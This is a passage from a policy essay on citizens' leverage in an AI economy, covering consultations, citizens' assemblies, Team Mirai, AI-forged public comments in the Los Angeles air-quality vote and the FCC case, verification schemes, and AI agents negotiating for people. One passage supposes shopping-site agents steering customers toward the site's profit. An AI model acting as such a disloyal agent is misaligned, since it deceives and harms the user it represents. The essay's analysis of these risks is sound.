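Eight volunteer groups then combined the public's ideas with their own. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists the nine resulting priorities, including childcare, housing, a developed riverfront, a larger convention centre and a coordinated campaign to promote the area. Because the volunteers mixed the two sources, it is hard to tell which priorities depended on the online votes. The county's governing body received the plan at a meeting on 30 April 2026. WNKY's *Warren County eyes future growth* (2026) reports that officials discussed the initiative there but mentions no vote on it.

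The clearest effects so far are on plans for the riverfront. County officials were already planning to redevelop it, and Gorman told County News that the public's support had persuaded them to go "full steam ahead". They are also considering an amphitheatre there because of the feedback.

The votes may have more influence on land use. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) says staff have reorganised the data to help write a new county plan, which they expect to finish by the end of 2027. They also planned more public meetings and surveys for the second half of 2026.

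Residents didn't threaten to withhold anything, and they didn't need to on the riverfront, because the county's leaders already wanted to redevelop it and few people stood to lose. Land use creates sharper conflicts, because a rule that protects a neighbourhood or a farm can cost a developer millions of dollars. If the county sides with residents in such a dispute, that will be better evidence that the consultation gave them influence.

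### How often governments take the advice

A *citizens' assembly* involves fewer people than an online consultation but requires more of them. Organisers choose the members by lot, and experts brief them. The members then deliberate for days or months before making recommendations.

In 2020, the OECD published one of the largest comparisons of what public authorities do with recommendations from assemblies and similar bodies. It identified nearly 300 of these bodies and had information on implementation for 55. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. These percentages may overstate how often authorities act on recommendations, because those that did may have been more likely to keep a record of it.

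These percentages also count easy and difficult recommendations equally. Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues (2018) followed several hundred proposals from public consultations in Spanish towns and cities. Local governments were more likely to adopt proposals that were cheap, left existing policy unchanged and already had support inside the municipality. A government could therefore accept most of an assembly's recommendations and still reject all the difficult ones.

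Estimates of how many proposals a government adopted can differ widely even for a single assembly. President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, and its 150 members made 149 proposals. Vergne says in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60% of them are now in force, but gives no source. In early 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% that the government had adopted unchanged. Much of the gap is probably due to whether the count includes proposals that the government weakened. The members themselves gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

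Ireland has a stronger record on constitutional questions. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%. The assembly made the proposal easier for politicians to take up, but the constitution required a referendum, so voters made the final decision once the government had called one.

### Team Mirai: from suggestions to seats

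Japan's Team Mirai also uses AI to gather opinions, but it puts the results into an election manifesto. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, is a software engineer who came fifth out of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He let the public propose changes to his platform and, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now*, accepted 87 of them. He founded the party in May 2025 and it won its first seat in the upper house of parliament that July.

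For Japan's lower house election of February 2026, Team Mirai used a chatbot that explained its proposals and asked for people's views. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that the party's policy app collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. The main parties were promising to cut the sales tax. After reviewing dozens of public suggestions on the subject, Team Mirai proposed keeping the tax and helping families through a child tax credit and lower social insurance payments.

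It won 3.8 million votes, or 6.7% of the party-list vote, and 11 of the 465 seats. It had enough votes for two more seats, but they went to other parties because it had run out of eligible candidates in one region.

The result doesn't show that people voted for the party because of its AI tools. The party received about one suggestion for every 630 people who voted for it, so most of its voters probably never made one. Some may have liked its position on tax or wanted a new party. Sanders and Schneier, who admire the project, note that the party did nearly twice as well among voters with no party loyalty as in the whole electorate.

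Seats still gave the party powers and resources that a consultation can't provide. Its legislators can vote on laws and question ministers. Its public funding rose from about $1 million a year to about $5 million, which lets it hire engineers without relying on wealthy donors. Sanders and Schneier also report that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) agreed to use two of its tools, one that explains bills and another that tracks political money.

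But Team Mirai's 11 seats give it little leverage over the government. The LDP won 316 seats, according to *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (2026), and needs only 233 for a majority. Even if 80 of its members rebelled, it could pass an ordinary bill in the lower house without Team Mirai. The ruling coalition lacks a majority in the upper house, but Team Mirai has only one of the 248 seats there. The government can get the votes it needs from the Democratic Party for the People, a larger opposition party, which therefore has more bargaining power. A small party gains power when a government can't pass its laws without it, as a worker does when a firm can't find a replacement.

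A majority can also change the rules that give a small party its seats. On 1 December 2026 the lower house passed a bill to abolish 31 of its 176 proportional seats, the only kind Team Mirai holds there. Jiji Press's *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026) reports that Team Mirai and four other parties opposed it. Xinhua's *Lower house passage of bill to cut seats draws criticism in Japan* (2026) reports that all four experts a parliamentary committee consulted also opposed it. The bill still needs to pass the upper house.

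If Team Mirai's seats fell in proportion, it would have nine instead of eleven. But the bill's effect is harder to predict because it also introduces a new formula for allocating seats, according to News On Japan's *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Proportional Representation Seats*. The new formula usually treats small parties better than the current one. Even so, an opponent quoted in Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc, DPFP agree to cut 31 lower house seats* (2026) said the LDP's own estimates showed the ruling coalition's share of seats rising by several percentage points.

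People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, and votes, unlike spending power, don't depend on income. A platform that helps millions of people agree on what to vote for could therefore give them real power, as long as elections remain fair and the winners can carry out their promises.

### Assemblies with legal powers

Vergne proposes permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens as an answer to the intelligence curse, the official neglect that Drago and Laine predict. He argues that elections are too slow to keep up with AI and that lobbyists have too much influence over legislatures. Separate panels would oversee AI safety, the economic transition and people's rights, and another would settle conflicts between them. Members could use AI to translate expert evidence and look for counter-arguments.

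Random selection would make it hard for a company to know in advance whom to influence. But Vergne doesn't explain what would force a government to obey an assembly, and his main example is the French convention, which could only make recommendations. Belgium's German-speaking region has gone a little further. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council there has organised assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects, though it still makes the decision.

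An assembly would have leverage that didn't depend on its members' jobs or spending if the law required its consent for something a company or government needed. Suppose a company couldn't open a large AI data centre without the approval of a 150-member assembly, and each month of delay cost it $100 million. The members could threaten the company with a far larger loss than the roughly $4 million a month in cancelled subscriptions that QuitGPT's organisers claimed.

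This power would also give the company a strong reason to get round the assembly. It could build in another country, or lobby, bribe or threaten members once it knew their names. Short terms and secret ballots would help protect members, and several countries could agree to require the same approval.

The legislature could also take the assembly's power away. Voters might punish it for doing so, but only if they noticed and cared enough to change their votes. Putting the assembly in the constitution would protect it better. In Japan, for example, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and then a majority in a referendum, so a government couldn't abolish such an assembly without the voters' approval.

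## AI-written letters and public comments

Few places have an assembly with legal powers, so people who want something from a government between elections mostly email a legislator or comment on a rule an agency has proposed. Unlike a strike, these messages withhold nothing, but they can influence an official who takes them as evidence that voters care about an issue and might act on it. AI can now write them in seconds, which makes them easier to send but weaker as evidence.

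### Why officials count letters

Writing to a legislator used to take some effort, so people who hardly cared rarely bothered. A letter was therefore evidence that its writer cared, as joining a march is. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public consultation relies on this effort. If AI reduces it to zero, he asked, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

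Suppose a citizen who cares strongly about a proposed rule writes with probability 0.20, and an indifferent one with probability 0.01. The first is 20 times as likely to write. If AI raises these probabilities to 0.50 and 0.40, the first is only 1.25 times as likely to write. In a town of 10,000 adults, the official would receive:

| | From people who care | From indifferent people | Total letters | Share from people who care |
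|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 1,000 people care | 200 | 90 | 290 | 69% |
| Before AI, 2,000 people care | 400 | 80 | 480 | 83% |
| With AI, 1,000 people care | 500 | 3,600 | 4,100 | 12% |
| With AI, 2,000 people care | 1,000 | 3,200 | 4,200 | 24% |

Before AI, when twice as many people care about an issue, the official gets 66% more mail and would probably notice. With AI, the increase is only about 2%, even though every letter in the example comes from a real resident who chose to send it. Forged letters are even worse evidence of public concern, because they arrive regardless of what the supposed senders think.

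These probabilities are invented, but something similar has happened to job applications. Workers on Freelancer.com send a written proposal with each bid for a short project. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job used to improve a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Once language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

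*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site after it gave some workers a tool that writes proposals with one click. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which proposals were written with it. Citizens who still write their own letters may lose influence in the same way.

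### An experiment on state legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether American state legislators would respond to AI-written emails. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote hundreds more using these as examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between student-written and AI-written ones.

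In *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes they were up to about four percentage points lower for the AI-written emails.

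These replies show that many offices didn't dismiss the AI-written emails as spam. They don't show that any legislator read the emails, believed them or changed a vote. An office may answer a doubtful message in case a real voter sent it. The students' letters weren't from constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter and can't show how legislators would have treated a real one.

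Some legislators later said they spotted fakes because the emails lacked local details and, in small districts, because they didn't recognise the names. One email from "Rebecca Johnson" described the writer as a single father. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, and a campaign could easily give them the name of a local school or road.

### The air-quality vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on two rules for furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric models and charged fees on gas ones. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and voted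 them down seven to five.

A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, but he didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. That makes the gas company an obvious suspect but doesn't show that it paid.

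It also isn't certain that AI wrote the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that it did, but confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which real residents clicking a button could plausibly produce.

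To check the emails, the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on them, and five replied. Two had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of forged emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Staff were also suspicious because several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

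It is also unclear how much the emails influenced the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an effect, and Klink, who sells such campaigns, said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about costs.

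Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), whose writer watched the meeting, reports that many board members cited concerned residents when explaining their votes. One who voted no said constituents were ready to run him out of town. He may have heard that from people he knew, the emails or both. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided it by persuading only two people.

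Environmental groups demanded that California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney open a criminal investigation, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators made a similar request in March. Neither prosecutor had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case. The board sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

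Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, comments opposing air-quality rules arrived through another company's platform, and ten people whose names were on them denied sending them.

### Eighteen million fake comments

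People can forge public opinion without AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

About 8.5 million of the comments the FCC received on net neutrality came from a campaign by the broadband industry, which wanted the rules repealed. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) puts the campaign's cost at $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California who supported net neutrality and used an automated script, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

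The commission repealed the rules, as it had proposed to do before the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably gave it political cover more than a reason to act. Federal agencies must consider comments (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021), but they don't have to side with the majority.

The 2017 fakes were easy to spot because so many were copies. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Language models remove that clue by writing a different letter for every name. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from comments on US federal rules, groups near-identical comments together to find mass campaigns, but paraphrasing by a language model defeats the method.

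### Checking who sent a comment

The simplest check is to ask senders for a postcode or email them a confirmation link. A link is harder to fake than a postcode, which is easy to invent, but it also excludes real people who don't respond. If Southern California's air district had counted only the senders who confirmed their emails, it would have kept two of the 172 it contacted. Sending the link as soon as someone submits a comment would probably get more responses. The district has considered setting up a secure comment portal and requiring proof that every sender is human.

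Stronger checks require people to reveal more about themselves. A person criticising the police, a landlord or an employer may have good reason to stay anonymous. California's open-meetings law lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. Planners told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks could discourage people from commenting. Each extra step also excludes some people who lack identity documents, a fixed address or confidence with computers.

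Officials could use cryptography to limit each person to one comment per proposal without learning their name. A trusted body would check each person's identity once and issue a digital credential for submitting comments. The student in California couldn't have used such a credential 7.7 million times. The broadband companies would have had to recruit real people, and at an assumed $5 each, 8.5 million comments would have cost $42.5 million, ten times what they spent. However, people could still sell or lend their credentials, and the issuer could shut someone out of public debate by refusing them one.

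Neither kind of check restores the effort that once made a letter informative. All 4,100 letters in the earlier example would pass both, because real residents sent them, but the official would still learn almost nothing about how many people cared.

A California law excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on rules, speak at public meetings or request government records. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, after unanimous votes listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but the law sets no numerical limit.

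If Clevinger is right that no AI was involved, the ban wouldn't cover the CiviClick emails even if someone forged the names, though other fraud laws might. The law also lets agencies use the tools that AI developers must provide to identify their systems' output. But most public comments are text, and according to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the developers' obligation covers images, audio and video.

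Kreps and Kriner cited accuracy of close to 90% for software that detects AI-written text. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of human writing, an agency relying on it would throw out 1,000 of every 10,000 human-written comments. It would also throw out comments from people who had used AI to express their own opinions. Labelling AI-written comments instead of removing them might achieve little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and an AI label made no significant difference. Officials may be more sceptical than the members of the public in that study.

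### Asking a random sample

Officials could poll randomly chosen people instead of counting letters. A campaign can't improve its result by sending more messages, because it doesn't decide whom the pollster contacts. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates public opinion to within about three percentage points, whether in a city or among the air district's 17 million residents.

Polls cost money that small agencies may not have, and many people don't answer them. They are also poor at finding a small group with a lot at stake. If a new road would destroy the homes of 500 people in a city of 50,000, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Letters used to bring such people to an official's attention. Because officials decide when to hold a poll and what to ask, residents can't use one to raise a problem that officials would rather ignore.

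Kreps and Kriner also recommend more town meetings. Attending one still takes an evening, so it remains a sign that someone cares about the issue. But a retired homeowner can spare the time more easily than a nurse on night shifts or a parent without childcare. Online comments became common during the pandemic partly because they let people who can't easily attend meetings take part.

### People who couldn't take part before

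The old system also favored anyone who wrote well, knew the rules or could pay a lawyer, and companies had all of these advantages long before AI. Someone who speaks little English, or whose disability makes writing difficult, can now explain a problem to a chatbot and send an official a clear letter. Cui and colleagues found that the proposal-writing tool helped most when workers had previously written less tailored proposals. The tool therefore helped weaker writers catch up, although it also made proposals less useful to employers.

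In Britain, Hannah and Paul George built an AI service called Objector after opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They estimate that they spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning system. The service searches a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and drafts letters and speeches. It gives residents some of the help that developers get from planning consultants.

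AI help is most valuable when a comment contains something officials didn't know. Suppose a resident uses AI to read a 900-page environmental review and finds that its traffic estimate leaves out a school. That objection is just as valid if AI wrote the letter, and it only needs to be sent once. It can also give the resident some leverage, because American courts can overturn a rule when the agency ignored an important objection.

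AI can also remove useful information from a letter. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) predicts that officials will find AI-edited messages more polite and respectful but less urgent. If so, a tenant whose ceiling is about to collapse may do better to send her own angry email without AI edits.

Opponents of California's law worry that officials will use it to ignore people. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, argued that an agency could declare someone an AI and refuse to answer a records request. It also warned that the law could deter journalists and researchers who use AI to send the same request to many agencies.

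Officials have a practical problem with volume, even when every comment is genuine. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Cabaldon asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. One clerk spending a minute on each comment would need more than eight working weeks to read 20,000. AI could group the comments by argument and pick out any new facts, which would keep useful comments from getting lost. But officials would then be reading a summary, and a resident couldn't easily tell whether it included her point.

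Officials who stop trusting the volume of mail may pay more attention to people and groups they already know. As tailored proposals on Freelancer.com became less informative, the correlation between workers' reputation scores and employers' replies rose by 22%. Officials might similarly favour a trade association, or a union that can bring 500 members to a meeting. Tenants who had just started organising would have no track record, and their letters would be harder to distinguish from those of a paid campaign.

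## Personal AI agents that bargain for citizens

An AI system that can write a citizen's letter to an official could also negotiate for her. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that everyone have an AI agent to do this. The agents could communicate within seconds, so thousands of people could bargain with a company as one group without anyone organising them.

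### How a coalition would form

The proposal builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who studied activities that harm other people, such as a factory polluting its neighbours' air. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes the usual version of his theorem, in which rational people arrive at the best use of resources without outside help if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. In practice, the neighbours have to find each other, agree on a price, negotiate with the factory and check that it keeps its word. Economists call the expense of doing this *transaction costs*, and it is one reason governments regulate pollution instead of leaving it to private deals.

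Krier expects agents to remove most of these costs. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. In his main example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition, which he calls a "digital union", and name one price for accepting the pollution. He thinks this would help poor neighbourhoods in particular, because polluters now expect little organised resistance there. Agents could also settle matters too small for anyone to negotiate today. For example, a delivery truck's agent might pay a few cents to use a street where a child has asthma, or pick another route if the fee was too high.

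Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes software that could do parts of this job. One tool would search people's posts, chats and stated wishes for others who want the same thing, so residents could find each other without a public campaign. Their agents would then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which could receive each side's private limits without revealing them. An AI auditor could inspect the factory's records and report whether the factory was keeping the deal, without disclosing its trade secrets.

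Forethought, a research group, thinks that people could build simple versions of many of these tools now, but that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet. It also warns that companies could use the same tools to collude against the public. Easier coordination should help 10,000 residents more than five factories, because the factories could already organise easily, as Olson pointed out. But complex negotiations may use a lot of computing power, so the factories might be able to afford the tools years before the residents can.

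Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents could make bargaining much cheaper. They add that an agent's time costs little, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them early. In January 2026, for example, an agent could have begun negotiating a holiday rental for summer 2027, which few people with jobs would have the patience to do.

These economists are less sure who would benefit. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because shoppers could easily compare prices, but the differences largely persisted. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to shopping agents by making prices more confusing, and they leave open whether agents will make people better off overall or mostly move money from one party to another.

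### The factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory earns $2 million a year from polluting, and the pollution does $300 of harm a year to each of 10,000 residents, or $3 million in total. Stopping the pollution would make the factory and the residents together $1 million a year better off.

If the residents have a legal right to clean air, the factory needs their permission to pollute. They would want at least $3 million for it, which is more than the factory would earn from polluting, so the pollution stops and the residents pay nothing. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it at least $2 million to stop. An even split of the $1 million gain would put the price at $2.5 million, or $250 per resident.

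The table also shows what happens if pollution earns the factory $4 million. It assumes that courts enforce whichever right exists and that every deal splits the gain evenly.

| Factory earns | Who holds the right | Each resident, without a coalition | Each resident, with a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Residents | No loss | No loss |
| $2 million | Factory | Loses $300 | Loses $250 |
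| $4 million | Residents | No loss | Gains $50 |
| $4 million | Factory | Loses $300 | Loses $300 |

When the factory earns $2 million and holds the right, forming a coalition saves each resident $50, and changing the law would save each another $250. Even if the residents' agents bargained the factory down to the least it would accept, $2 million, the coalition would save each resident $100, and changing the law would save another $200.

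Agents help in a different way when the residents hold the right and the factory earns $4 million. The factory can afford to pay $3.5 million for their permission, or $350 per household. Without agents, it would have to negotiate with 10,000 households and might give up. But if the factory holds the right, the residents can't offer enough to stop it, however well their agents negotiate.

The $300 also depends on what people can afford. If the residents lost their jobs and could pay only $150 each to avoid the pollution, they could raise at most $1.5 million. The factory would turn that down and keep polluting, even though the smoke would be just as bad for the residents' lungs. Residents with a right to clean air could still refuse permission. But Krier acknowledges that poor people may sell such a right cheaply because they need the money.

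### Why cheap bargaining may not be enough

Krier's 10,000 agents would certainly solve the part of the collective action problem caused by people being unable to find and talk to each other. Krier writes that they would solve the problem instantly, but when residents have to pay the factory to stop, they can still free ride. Suppose 8,000 residents have agreed to pay $250 each, which covers the factory's minimum of $2 million. The agents of the other 2,000 serve their users best by offering nothing. Agents might even free ride more than people do, since people sometimes chip in because it seems fair. The residents would still need something like a refund bonus or a compulsory local tax.

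A coalition that sells permission needs a rule for deciding when to accept. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person block the deal, as with the tenants' pledge. If a majority can decide for everyone, the factory could offer 5,001 residents $310 each and get permission for about $1.55 million, although the pollution does $3 million of harm. The factory's agent could make those offers as fast as the residents' agents could organise. Forethought proposes software that looks for loopholes like this before a group adopts its rules, but notes that people could also use it to find loopholes to exploit.

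Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept into software, which turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He argues that no homeowner would gain by exaggerating, because a higher figure could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase her own share.

That isn't always true. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $10,000 each, a tenth wants $20,000, and the developer would pay up to $300,000 in total. If all ten have to agree and receive the same payment, the price is $20,000 each. If the tenth homeowner enters $25,000, everyone's payment rises to $25,000 and the developer still accepts. Forethought concedes that there will always be some cases where people gain by lying, because mathematicians have proved that no mediator can remove the incentive without giving up many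 good deals. Krier would also make people pay a regular tax on the price they claim. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise someone who wouldn't sell for less.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers whether workers' agents could bargain over automation. In its model, a firm that automates a task saves on wages, but the workers it lays off then spend less, which reduces sales at every firm. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a task saves one of them $30 but reduces their combined sales by $40. The firm that automates loses only $4 of those sales, so it gains $26, while the other nine lose $36 in total. Every firm has the same incentive, and together they lose $10 on each task they automate.

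A worker's agent might win her severance pay, which would slow automation a little. Severance pay can't fix the larger problem, because most of the loss falls on rival firms that aren't part of the negotiation. The ten firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement, and the others would struggle to find out. *The AI Layoff Trap* therefore favours a tax on automation, which in this example would be $36 per task. The model is simplified, and it focuses mainly on the firms' lost profits rather than the workers' bargaining power. But its firms, like the residents who won't pay for clean air, would each gain by leaving the deal, so free communication doesn't help them.

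### Rights, inequality and broken promises

Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should hold a right. He calls that "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", because it determines who ends up richer. He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries, and let voters change them through elections. He describes today's democratic institutions as slow and captured by special interests, although he hopes agents will improve them. In the factory example, $250 for each resident depends on the law, so the residents would need those institutions to get it.

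On inequality, he points out that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's, and expects agents to become similarly cheap. Until then, governments could provide everyone with a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders, or give people vouchers for computing power. Everyone would have an equal vote, regardless of wealth, on some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character.

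The comparison with phones may not hold. Shahidi and colleagues note that if more computing power makes an agent a better negotiator, people will spend more on it when more is at stake. If each side spent 1% of its stake, the factory would spend $20,000 on its agent and each resident would spend $3. Together, the residents would have $30,000, so they might do better to share one powerful agent than to rely on 10,000 weak ones. Forethought envisages agents that represent whole coalitions.

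The hardest problem is that no outside authority can enforce a contract against the state, whereas a court can make a company pay if it breaks one. Krier attributes this point to Acemoglu, who calls it the problem of a "political Coase theorem". A government might, for example, promise citizens an annual income in return for accepting automated police. Once it no longer needed human officers, it could stop paying, however carefully the citizens' agents had drafted the agreement.

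Krier answers that a public record of every deal would make it politically damaging for rulers to break their promises, and that AI could audit public spending and look for signs of corruption, which would strengthen the institutions that restrain rulers. Forethought similarly proposes that AI compare public bodies' statements with their internal records. It expects some institutions to resist, and thinks the more ambitious versions would need new laws.

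Exposure works best against a ruler who still depends on citizens. A government that didn't could ignore the auditing system or switch it off.

### Stronger agents on the other side

Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that personal agents would protect people even if they were perfectly loyal, because companies and governments would have agents too and could afford better ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers.

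Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, and Kulveit expects AI to widen the gap. Both sides now depend on human brains. A company is limited by what its best employees can do and how well they work together, so a clever individual can sometimes beat it. AI would remove that limit for the company, and he thinks Google's decision-making would be easier to transfer to AI than a person's.

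He also expects companies to coordinate better than citizens. A company can design its agents to share information and follow one plan, while citizens' agents serve millions of people who want different things. In the factory example, some residents might work at the factory, and others might be about to move away. Their agents could discover these disagreements quickly but might not be able to settle them.

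Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to preserve and increase their power. He still thinks personal agents would help at the margin, and he doesn't want companies and governments to be the only ones with good agents.

Krier also relies on the state to define rights, run courts and prevent catastrophes that no payment could compensate for. He wants it to leave most other decisions to bargaining, whereas Kulveit wants institutions that actively take the citizens' side. Neither explains why a state would keep performing these roles once it no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes.

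### What happened when agents bargained

Kulveit wrote in June 2025 that nobody had a good theory of how AIs of unequal ability bargain with each other. Several experiments have since measured such bargaining. The one closest to everyday life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each one for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated in the company's messaging system without consulting the employees again.

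Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of them. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, and nobody knew which model they had.

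For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% to 13% of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a small study of colleagues trading cheap goods, and the company had no reason to make the market hostile.

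The finding is still a problem for Krier, who expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly. They can't do that if they don't know they are getting worse deals. A capable agent can also be disloyal. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents people bring with them and agents a shopping site provides. The site's own agent may be more convenient and know more about the products, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the site most. Sites could block outside agents, leaving customers with no alternative.

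An earlier experiment with larger purchases, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had nine models haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. Against a strong model, a weak buyer paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and a weak seller received 7% to 14% less. On a $30,000 car, that would cost the buyer up to about $600 and the seller up to about $4,200. If the same pattern applied to wages or pollution rights, people would lose more from having a weak agent than they would when buying, because they would be the sellers.

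Some weaker models made worse mistakes. One accepted prices above its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Others revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. The models in that study are now old, but Liang and Xu found a similar gap between newer ones. In their 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, and the strongest group never did.

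Liang and Xu also found that the most capable model doesn't always get the best terms. When leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with each other, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, despite being highly capable. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that in all five models it tested, the side with less information got the larger share of the gains, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. A company that knows more than its customers may therefore not always benefit when AI agents negotiate, though that could change with the next models.

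Instructions may matter as well. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, but in Liang and Xu's negotiations, the split of the gains depended most on how patient each agent had been told to be. Users can choose that setting, so someone who urgently needs rent money could tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait for months.

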